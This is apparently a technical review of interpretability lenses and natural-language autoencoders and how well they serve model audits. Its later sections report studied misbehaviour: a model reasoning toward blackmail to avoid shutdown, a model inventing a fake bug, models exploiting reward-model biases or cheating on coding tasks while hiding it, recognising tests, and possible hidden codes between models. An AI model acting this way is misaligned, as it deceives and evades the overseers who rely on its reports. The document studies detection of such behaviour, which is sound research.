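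Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". The same project found that these tokens appeared in the lens at the end of crossword clues, lines of verse and other ambiguous text, which Gurnee and colleagues had not reported. The researchers steered against these tokens on six prompts, with 50 responses to each. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the model normally explained the pun, but with steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls the result preliminary. The researchers chose the prompts by hand, used the strongest steering that left the model coherent, and found that simply removing the vectors had little effect.

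### How much the Jacobian adds to the logit lens

In Anthropic's own tests, a J-lens that includes only effects at the same position beats the logit lens by a small margin, and most of the full J-lens's advantage comes from including later positions. For example, on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan". At that point the word is very unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon, and the J-lens measures the latter. Nanda points out that the usual argument for the J-lens, that it corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, may therefore not be the main reason it scores better.

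However, those tests count a concept as found if it appears at any layer. The logit lens already works well in late layers, so the tests could miss an advantage that exists only in the middle layers. When Yan and colleagues counted every layer and position at which a concept appeared, the same-position lens reached 91% of the full lens's count. Later positions therefore seem to matter less when every appearance of a concept is counted, though this result comes from a different model and doesn't include the logit lens.

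The Jacobian may add little to interventions in later layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* gave the Italian model Minerva-7B prompts that contained a falsehood. In 25 cases the model repeated the falsehood even though the J-lens showed the true answer. Removing the J-lens direction for the false word at layers 19 to 29 restored the true answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the true word, restored none. But removing the false word's plain unembedding row, which requires no Jacobian, also restored true answers.

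The study also removed the direction of a truth probe that was 77% accurate at layer 10, but this restored no answers. It concludes that a decodable direction need not control a model's output. That conclusion agrees with earlier evidence, but the experiment does not compare probes and lenses fairly. The probe separated true statements from false ones in general, at an early layer, while the lens direction was specific to the word the model was about to output. A probe for that word at the same layers as the lens direction would have been a fairer comparison.

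### The failure on GPT-2

One replication on GPT-2 found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. Its author, who was new to the field and used AI to write the code, tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model finally predicted. On the small model, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On the medium model, the author counts one layer of 23 as better for the J-lens, but the ranks there were practically equal, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

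A second test, at layer 9 of the small model, covered the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens did worse on all five, by 8 to 9 natural-log units, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. On the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 units for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth.

Several explanations are possible, and they don't exclude each other.

**Choice of task.** Neither test measures whether the lens can find an unspoken intermediate concept. The first measures next-token prediction, at which the J-lens is also worse than the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second seems fairer because the J-lens includes effects on later text, but a lens can rank a relevant concept highly and still give a low probability to the exact words that follow, many of which are words like "the".

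GPT-2 uses much the same coordinates from layer to layer, which is why the logit lens worked on it and why a Jacobian has less to correct.

**Fitting.** Refitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Huang and Wang found that the amount of text also had little effect on the broad pattern of lens vectors across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which was visible with one text and close to final with 100. The first few tokens of each text mattered much more. GPT-2 has unusually large activations there, and leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. It still lost at every layer, but its rank kept improving up to the largest number of omitted positions tested, so the fit may not have been the best possible.

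In the online tutorial mentioned earlier, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of intermediate concepts in a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Model size alone therefore can't explain the failure, unless the minimum size the J-lens needs is between 0.36 and 0.8 billion parameters.

The choice of task is the most convincing explanation for the result of the first test, because the same result occurs on Claude. Running the intermediate-concept prompts on GPT-2 would show whether anything else is wrong, if GPT-2 can answer them.

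The replication also showed that rank-based scores can mislead, because a lens can score well by predicting common tokens regardless of the activations. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens suddenly had the better score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top word was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

### Other tests on Qwen, Gemma and Llama

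*JLence*, one person's reimplementation of the J-lens, covers two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that five of six main findings hold. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at picking the model's next token. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens led, for example by 11% to 3% at layer 19.

The J-lens did clearly better on a different test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the model had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" near the top from about layer 7, and the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. So the better lens depends on the test, even within one model. This prompt is a poor test of two-step reasoning, though, because the Eiffel Tower is itself in Paris, and a model could go straight from the tower to the city without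 working out the country.

*JLence* also repeated the swap of "France" for "China", which changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. It added a control that the Claude example lacked, applying the same swap to a question about Germany's capital. The answer should have remained Berlin. It did in Qwen2.5-7B, but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma gave Beijing a probability of 0.72. In Gemma, the edit seems to replace any European country with China. This control would be worth running on Claude, because changing several answers about France shows that the edit has wide effects but does not show that it affects only France.

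The finding that did not replicate was selectivity, the claim that a model needs its J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks. In Gemma, removing 40 J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for random directions. On routine tasks, removing the J-space directions reduced performance by 17%, compared with 43% for random directions. Swapping Spanish for French also changed the language in which Gemma continued a passage, whereas Claude had continued in Spanish.

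*JLence* attributes this to the size of the models, but the methods differed too. The Gemma test removed the same 40 directions from every activation, while Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors at each position. On the smaller Qwen models, *JLence* did remove the active vectors, and again the damage was no more selective than with random directions. In the language swap, Gurnee and colleagues changed only the tokens of the question, and an edit that also covers the continuation could easily change its language. The failure is therefore good evidence that selectivity isn't easy to reproduce in small models, but weaker evidence that they lack it.

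An AI agent ran the experiments in *J-space, open models* almost autonomously and wrote most of the text. Elie, who disclaims expertise in the field, says the human contribution was some of the ideas and discussion of the results. One experiment measured how long a small change to an activation keeps affecting the output. If the middle layers retain information, one might expect changes there to affect the output for longest.

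In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in the middle layers seemed to level off after about 12 tokens, but in texts of 4,096 tokens it kept falling. In a Qwen model, the effect at a distance of 96 tokens was 26% of the effect at 12 tokens, not 56% as the shorter texts had suggested. Changes in the early layers had the longest-lasting effects, followed by changes in the middle layers and then the last ones. This is evidence against the literal claim that the middle layers are where information persists. But the measurement averages over many directions and contexts, so it could miss a few concepts that the model retrieves much later.

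In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used a laptop to steer Qwen3-1.7B with J-lens vectors for a few chosen words. This worked for simple behaviour, such as writing in capitals, but was unreliable for behaviour that a few words can't describe. The choice of words can matter as much as the lens. When Donnelly and colleagues used Anthropic's readout to score Qwen3.5-27B's awareness of being tested, the median AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. A longer list of words raised it to 0.72.

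*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses stricter controls than most of these tests. It studies language-model agents that give in to a majority, and finds that they still represent the premise behind their original answer. The researchers fixed the range of layers in advance for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They measured how often the relevant concept appeared in the lens's top 100 words and subtracted the rate for a control concept, so a lens that showed both equally often would score zero. They also refitted the Gemma lens, because the published one was fitted to the base model and their agents used the instruction-tuned version.

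### The R-lens: changing the gradients

In roughly the first third of a model, most J-lens readings are noise. This could mean that the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there. *R-lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the lens fails. Errors build up as gradients pass back through many layers, so readings from the earliest layers should be the least accurate.

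The R-lens has the same formula as the J-lens, but computes its matrix with *layerwise relevance propagation*. This technique divides a network's output among its inputs, so that the shares add up to the output. In practice, this means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, without changing the model's own calculations. The R-lens applies the technique using three rules.

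Before most calculations, a transformer normalises the activation, rescaling it to a standard size. Suppose it does this by dividing the activation by its length. The activation $h = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling $h$ would give the same result, so the derivative in the direction of $h$ is zero, and multiplying the Jacobian by $h$ gives (0, 0). The R-lens treats the length as a constant. The matrix then divides any vector by 5, so multiplying it by $h$ gives (0.6, 0.8), the correct output.

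**Activation functions.** The R-lens treats the gate in Swish as a constant, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.

The MLP layers in these models multiply two quantities that both depend on the activation. For example, if $y = (2x)(3x)$ and $x = 1$, the output is 6 and the derivative is 12. Multiplying the derivative by $x$ gives 12, twice the output, because the derivative has one term for each factor and each term equals 6. The R-lens halves each term, which gives 6.

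These rules reduce a mismatch in the J-lens, which multiplies a matrix meant for small changes by a whole activation. With the R-lens rules, the product accounts for what these steps output rather than how they would respond to a small change. Some mismatch remains because the rules leave attention unchanged and the lens still averages over other texts. However, an R-lens vector is no longer an average gradient, so a small step along it need not raise the word's score faster than a step in any other direction.

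The post tests R-lenses and J-lenses on five kinds of prompt with a known concept, counting how often the concept is among the lens's top ten words at each layer. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released lenses form matched pairs, fitted on the same 25 texts and differing only in their gradients. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens in the smallest models, but it did better in all the others, by a margin that grew with model size. The margin was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

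Some concepts appear much earlier in the R-lens than in the J-lens. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens shows it at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. Most concepts eventually appear in the J-lens too, so the post recommends the R-lens mainly for following a computation through the layers.

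The researchers also tested the models on 30 multi-step questions while removing each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction in nearly all models. Two of the smaller models were exceptions when the edit covered only the first half of the layers.

*R-lens* concludes that early layers contain concepts the model could put into words, but the readings alone don't establish this. Both lenses include an estimate of what the later layers do, so "Japan" at layer 2 might be what those layers usually derive from "sushi", not something the model has already worked out. The tuned lens can show an answer too early for a similar reason. The ablations don't rule out this explanation, because removing the information a concept is derived from would also stop the model from reaching it. The researchers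 also trained probes to find the earliest layer at which a concept is readable. For landmarks, the R-lens showed the concept at an earlier layer than the probe could identify it. Either the probe was too weak to detect the concept, or the lens showed it before the model had computed it.

The researchers also grouped the layers of Qwen 3.6 27B by the similarity of their lens vectors, and found four or five bands with the J-lens but two or three with the R-lens. The boundaries of a workspace therefore depend partly on the lens used to find them.

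### The J++ lens: choosing which gradients to keep

The J-lens gives equal weight to every source position in its corpus. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens, published in October 2026, is meant to filter them out. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the details:

1. Collect activations at one layer and sort them into eight clusters of similar activations.
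2. Average the Jacobians within each cluster, using the R-lens rules for the backward pass.
3. Give each cluster a weight, chosen so that the combined lens shows the intermediate concept on a set of labelled prompts. One prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should show "heart".
4. Add up the weighted matrices:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

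A final step removes spurious tokens that remain in the readings. The clusters are used only to fit the lens. The result is one matrix per layer, which researchers use exactly like the original.

If each weight equalled the share of positions in its cluster, the formula would give the ordinary average. Suppose 80% of positions give "spider" the vector (0, 1) and the other 20% give it (5, 0), which is noise. The ordinary average is (1, 0.8), which points more towards the noise than the concept. A weight of zero for the second cluster restores the direction (0, 1). Ayonrinde and Lindsey say that the learned weights mostly work this way, by discarding clusters that produce poor readings. Yan and colleagues' filter also discards part of the data, but it keeps the strongest Jacobians regardless of the readings they produce. That may be risky, since some very large activations made the lens worse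 in the GPT-2 replication.

The learned weights make the J++ lens partly a supervised method. The J-lens is defined without any examples of intermediate concepts, so their appearance in its readings is informative. Their appearance in J++ readings is less informative because the weights were chosen to produce it. With only eight weights per layer, the J++ lens has little room to memorise examples, compared with a tuned lens, whose matrix has about 17 million entries for a model with 4,096-entry activations. But the weights could still favour clusters that show the expected step whether or not the model takes it, because the labels record what a researcher thinks the model must work out.

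A weight can also be negative, and the lens then subtracts a cluster's average effect. The resulting vectors don't describe how a small change affects the output in any set of contexts. Swaps and ablations are still fair tests of these vectors, because the weights are chosen for readings and not for the effects of interventions.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens shows intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They give no figures in their short update and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their tests also resemble the tasks used to choose the weights, so success on a different kind of task would be stronger evidence.

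The backdoor experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a separate test of the J++ lens, because the labelled prompts had nothing to do with backdoors. When they decoded the differences between two models' weights, the J++ lens ranked the revealing word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings, and put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12. The results were mixed when they decoded differences in activations, which are closer to what the lens is designed to read. They didn't test the R-lens separately, so the improvement could come from the changed gradients, the learned weights or both. A common set of tests would help to separate these effects. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many variants, points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark designed for comparing such lenses.

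## Reading longer concepts, and use in model audits

The J++ lens still decodes activations into single tokens, so it can't show a concept that takes several tokens to write. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model reads the emails, the J-lens shows "black", the first token of "blackmail". An auditor might infer "blackmail" from the context, but the same token begins "black hole" and "black coffee".

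Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens would lose their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. A gradient for the whole phrase is hard to compute because the model scores the second token only after the first is in the text. The template lens avoids this problem, but only for words that someone has listed in advance. Several newer methods use a language model to propose the phrases.

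### The oracle lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an *oracle lens* for Claude Haiku 4.5, which needs two additional models. The first, the reconstructor, learns from template-lens vectors to turn any phrase into a direction. The researchers then freeze it and train the second model, the oracle, by reinforcement learning. The oracle receives an activation $h$ and proposes phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a direction $r(p_i)$, and the oracle earns a higher reward the better these directions approximate the activation:

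$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, r(p_i), \qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

On new transcripts, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in whitened activations during the model's own turns. The rest could correspond to information that the model can't put into words, or to phrases that the oracle failed to find.

When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the oracle's phrases included "this dosage be toxic" before the model started to reply. For a Python function with a bug, they included "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the code would cause.

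At most positions, the phrases predict the coming text. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often comment on the situation instead. Gurnee and colleagues sampled continuations from Haiku 4.5 at these positions and found no such comments, so the oracle isn't just predicting what the model will write next. However, the published examples are selected, and two of the nine show the best of five attempts.

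### The Concept Lens

Training an oracle is expensive. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, estimate the cost at 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 GPU for one layer. Their *Concept Lens* needs about six minutes of calibration for 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, if a J-lens already exists. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". The method works as follows:

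1. Read the activation with the J-lens and pick tokens from several parts of the ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, "black" ranks eighth.
2. Give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. Put the candidate $C$ into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
4. Save the activations $h_t$ in the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position, and take a weighted average:

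$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t).$$

5. Pass both $v_C$ and the original activation through the lens, and score the candidate by how closely the two results agree in direction.

The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so any difference in its activations must come from the concept the model is remembering. If the original activation comes from another layer, an extra step finds the vector at that layer with the closest lens output.

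Gong and colleagues tested steps 3 and 4 on 500 words that are single tokens, such as "airport". They split each word into two tokens, derived a vector from the pieces, and looked for the most similar of the 500 words' J-lens vectors. The closest match was the right word at least 98% of the time in all five models. Averaging the two pieces' J-lens vectors instead gave the right word at most 67% of the time.

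The researchers then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts with an unspoken concept of several tokens. The table shows how often the concept reached the top ten at some middle layer, averaged over the five models. For the last column, they added the right concept to the candidates.

| Method | Concept found | Concept found when already a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 89.0% |
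| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The template lens did badly mainly because its list of 38,400 concepts included only 25.7% of the right ones. When every method had the right candidate, the difference between methods was much smaller, and in the largest model it almost disappeared.

Step 2 uses the prompt, so a candidate can come from the text instead of the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 90% of the time. The scoring step is meant to keep such guesses from ranking high. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a matched prompt, the ranking shifted to the other prompt's concept, so the score depends on the activation.

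Swapping the derived vectors put the new answer in the model's top ten and removed the old one in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. Swapping template vectors did so in at most 10% of trials. This is surprising because template swaps worked about as well as J-lens swaps on Claude. The difference may come from how each group scaled its edits.

The Concept Lens can also distinguish between prompts that lead to the same answer. In one pair of puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although one puzzle contained a contradiction. The top reading was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

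### Reading images

Huang and Wang designed their MC-Lens for models that process images and text. These models divide a picture into patches, process them in a vision encoder, and pass the results to a language model. One half of the MC-Lens reads the language model, and the other reads the encoder, using gradients that run from each patch through the whole language model to the text positions at the end. A researcher can therefore check whether "bicycle" is already readable at the patch that shows the bicycle, before the language model combines the picture with the question.

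Images usually produce far more tokens than text. If an input had 900 image tokens, 90 text tokens and 10 formatting tokens, an ordinary average would give the image 90% of the weight. The language-model half of the MC-Lens averages within each group first, so each group gets a third of the weight.

Huang and Wang represent a concept with a set of tokens instead of one name. The set can capture a concept that the model spreads over several related words, though it doesn't form a phrase. Interventions with these sets redirected answers to visual questions that took several steps of reasoning. Larger sets generally had stronger effects, but some of that increase may come from a larger change to the activation.

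### Describing an activation in sentences

A *natural-language autoencoder* produces a paragraph instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a prompt in which an activation $h$ takes the place of one token, and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error,

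$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this indirect method: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

The two copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. At that stage, the descriptions recover 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, and the share rises to 60–80%.

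The objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

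False claims are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

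The method is also slow. A description takes about 500 tokens to write, compared with one matrix multiplication per layer for the J-lens.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Suppose a model reads a sentence about Alice, and a verbaliser correctly reports which country she comes from. The activation might contain the country, or it might contain only Alice's name, with the verbaliser supplying the country from its own training.

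In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information *privileged* if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's processing of another prompt, and needs no training if the activation came from the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. They used standard tasks for these methods, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. For comparison, they gave the same model the text and the question without any activations.

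| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

High scores on these tasks therefore don't show that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the input text. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most of the tasks. In a third experiment, they used a verbaliser that had learned facts the model under study had not. The verbaliser often answered with these facts, wrongly attributing them to the model.

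They did not test natural-language autoencoders, which have the advantage that the verbaliser isn't asked a question and so gets no hint about which answer would sound plausible. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser could still infer things that the activation doesn't encode. They also note that a language model with access to the input text would probably do well on the tests they used to track the autoencoder's progress.

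An intervention gives better evidence that the descriptions relate to what the model does. In one setting, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The reconstructor had therefore produced a direction that affects the model's answers, though this doesn't prove that the verbaliser's original description was based on the activation.

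This objection is weaker against the J-lens, because it applies the same matrix to every text and can't look up a fact about Alice. But like the R-lens, it may show a conclusion the model hasn't reached yet.

### Words that point to a hidden objective

An audit checks whether a model has aims or habits its developers didn't intend. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything in the blackmail test, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared when it changed course and "fake" as it described the addition. Removing the vectors for such words also changed models' behaviour in some tests, although such edits can work by changing what a model writes. These are selected transcripts, so they don't show how often the same words appear in harmless ones.

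Models trained to have a known flaw provide a better test. Gurnee and colleagues examined one that had learned to exploit biases in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. For instance, it had learned to expect higher scores for recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate and concealed the reason. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the flawed model.

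This is good evidence that the J-lens can find something the logit lens misses, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have discovered the objective. The researchers already knew which words to count, and most of the other top words were ordinary ones like "assistant" and "chat". Training a model so heavily on one subject may also make that subject unusually prominent in its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a full investigation of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the same kind of objective. An AI agent questioned the model, used interpretability tools, and had to explain the model's behavior. With a natural-language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

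The verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had the same knowledge of reward-model biases and might have mentioned them whatever the activation contained. Autoencoders trained at a later layer started with the same knowledge but did not mention the biases as a general phenomenon, which counts against this explanation. Where the mentions came from may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter for a claim that the model's activations represented reward models at a particular moment.

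### When one tool grades another

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to measure whether a model recognises a test. At each position, they average the log-probabilities the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtract the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and average the result over the middle layers.

They compared this score with a natural-language autoencoder on about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated unspoken awareness of a test at 198 positions. The J-lens score distinguished these from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

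That would still produce many false alarms. This AUC would be consistent with a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions and a quarter of the others. Across all 94,000 positions, that threshold would select about 23,600, of which only 158 would be flagged.

A more serious problem is that the autoencoder's labels may be wrong. The two methods could agree because both respond to the same superficial features, such as a fictional setting. Neither directly measures what the model believes. Donnelly and colleagues tested Anthropic's J-lens readout against the symbol their model had learned to write, and the readout did little better than chance. That test used a different model, different prompts and different labels, but its result is still a reason not to treat 0.853 as the lens's accuracy at detecting awareness.

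Gurnee and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect a model's awareness of being tested and checked whether the score changed too. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the score on all six sets of prompts. Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests lowered it on all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so the score is more useful for comparing versions of a prompt than for deciding whether a model recognised a particular test.

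The same question of ground truth affects a comparison of automated auditors. An investigator based on Opus 4.6 judged 18 claims about what the model was representing in six transcripts. It could request readings from the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder. A second model scored each judgement out of ten, with half the points for the right answer and half for the evidence. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. It did modestly better with the J-lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one.

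The right answers came from human analysis that relied on natural-language autoencoders, which gave the autoencoders an advantage. The J-lens was also at a disadvantage because the investigator could read only one layer. It did clearly worse on two transcripts, one about reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and one in which the model answered an English message in Russian (6.0 against 9.9).

In the second case, the disputed claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before reading the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian words that early, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points. Some independent evidence supports the autoencoder's claim. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. Other cues were enough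 to trigger the switch, so "vodka" wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show exactly when the model made the inference. Changing inputs and checking training records are better ways to test such claims than looking for agreement between two tools.

### Plain text and probes

A tool that reads activations is useful in an audit only if auditors learn more with it than from the transcript alone. All three investigators in the comparison had both the transcript and an interpretability tool, so it doesn't show how much the readings contributed. On one of Donnelly and colleagues' prompt sets, the prompt's first word predicted the symbol better than any of the methods that read activations.

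Simple text search also did well in the Haiku 3.5 investigation. The flawed model had learned about reward-model biases from invented documents in its pretraining data. When the agent could search only that data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help further. The autoencoder did help when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then spent most of its time on the later stages of training. The autoencoder is most useful to an auditor who has no access to the data or doesn't know what to search for.

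Linear probes are another alternative that takes little compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that probes might detect unspoken test awareness as well as their method does. In Donnelly and colleagues' comparison, probes did almost as well as the J-lens, though neither was reliable. Because probes need labelled examples, they suit monitoring for a known problem better than an open-ended search.

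### Why an empty reading proves little

An auditor who had used only the logit lens on the model with the hidden objective would have found neither "reward" nor "bias". The choice of prompt matters as well. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests, but nothing unusual on other subjects.

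Even a concept that the model states openly can be missing from the readings. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was in an evaluation, but the autoencoder detected this less often than simply reading the transcript did. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each response, and descriptions at positions right next to the statement didn't mention a test.

A lens can also miss a plan when the plan's key idea has no single-token name, or when the behaviour has become automatic and bypasses the J-space. Natural-language autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained and may be unable to describe some information, such as a backdoor's trigger.

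The more reliably a tool detects real problems, the more an empty reading should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the tool never gives a false alarm. If the tool detects 95% of such objectives, an empty reading lowers the probability to about 5%. If it detects 60%, the probability falls only to about 29%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate on models with deliberately trained flaws, but the rate may be lower for unplanned flaws.
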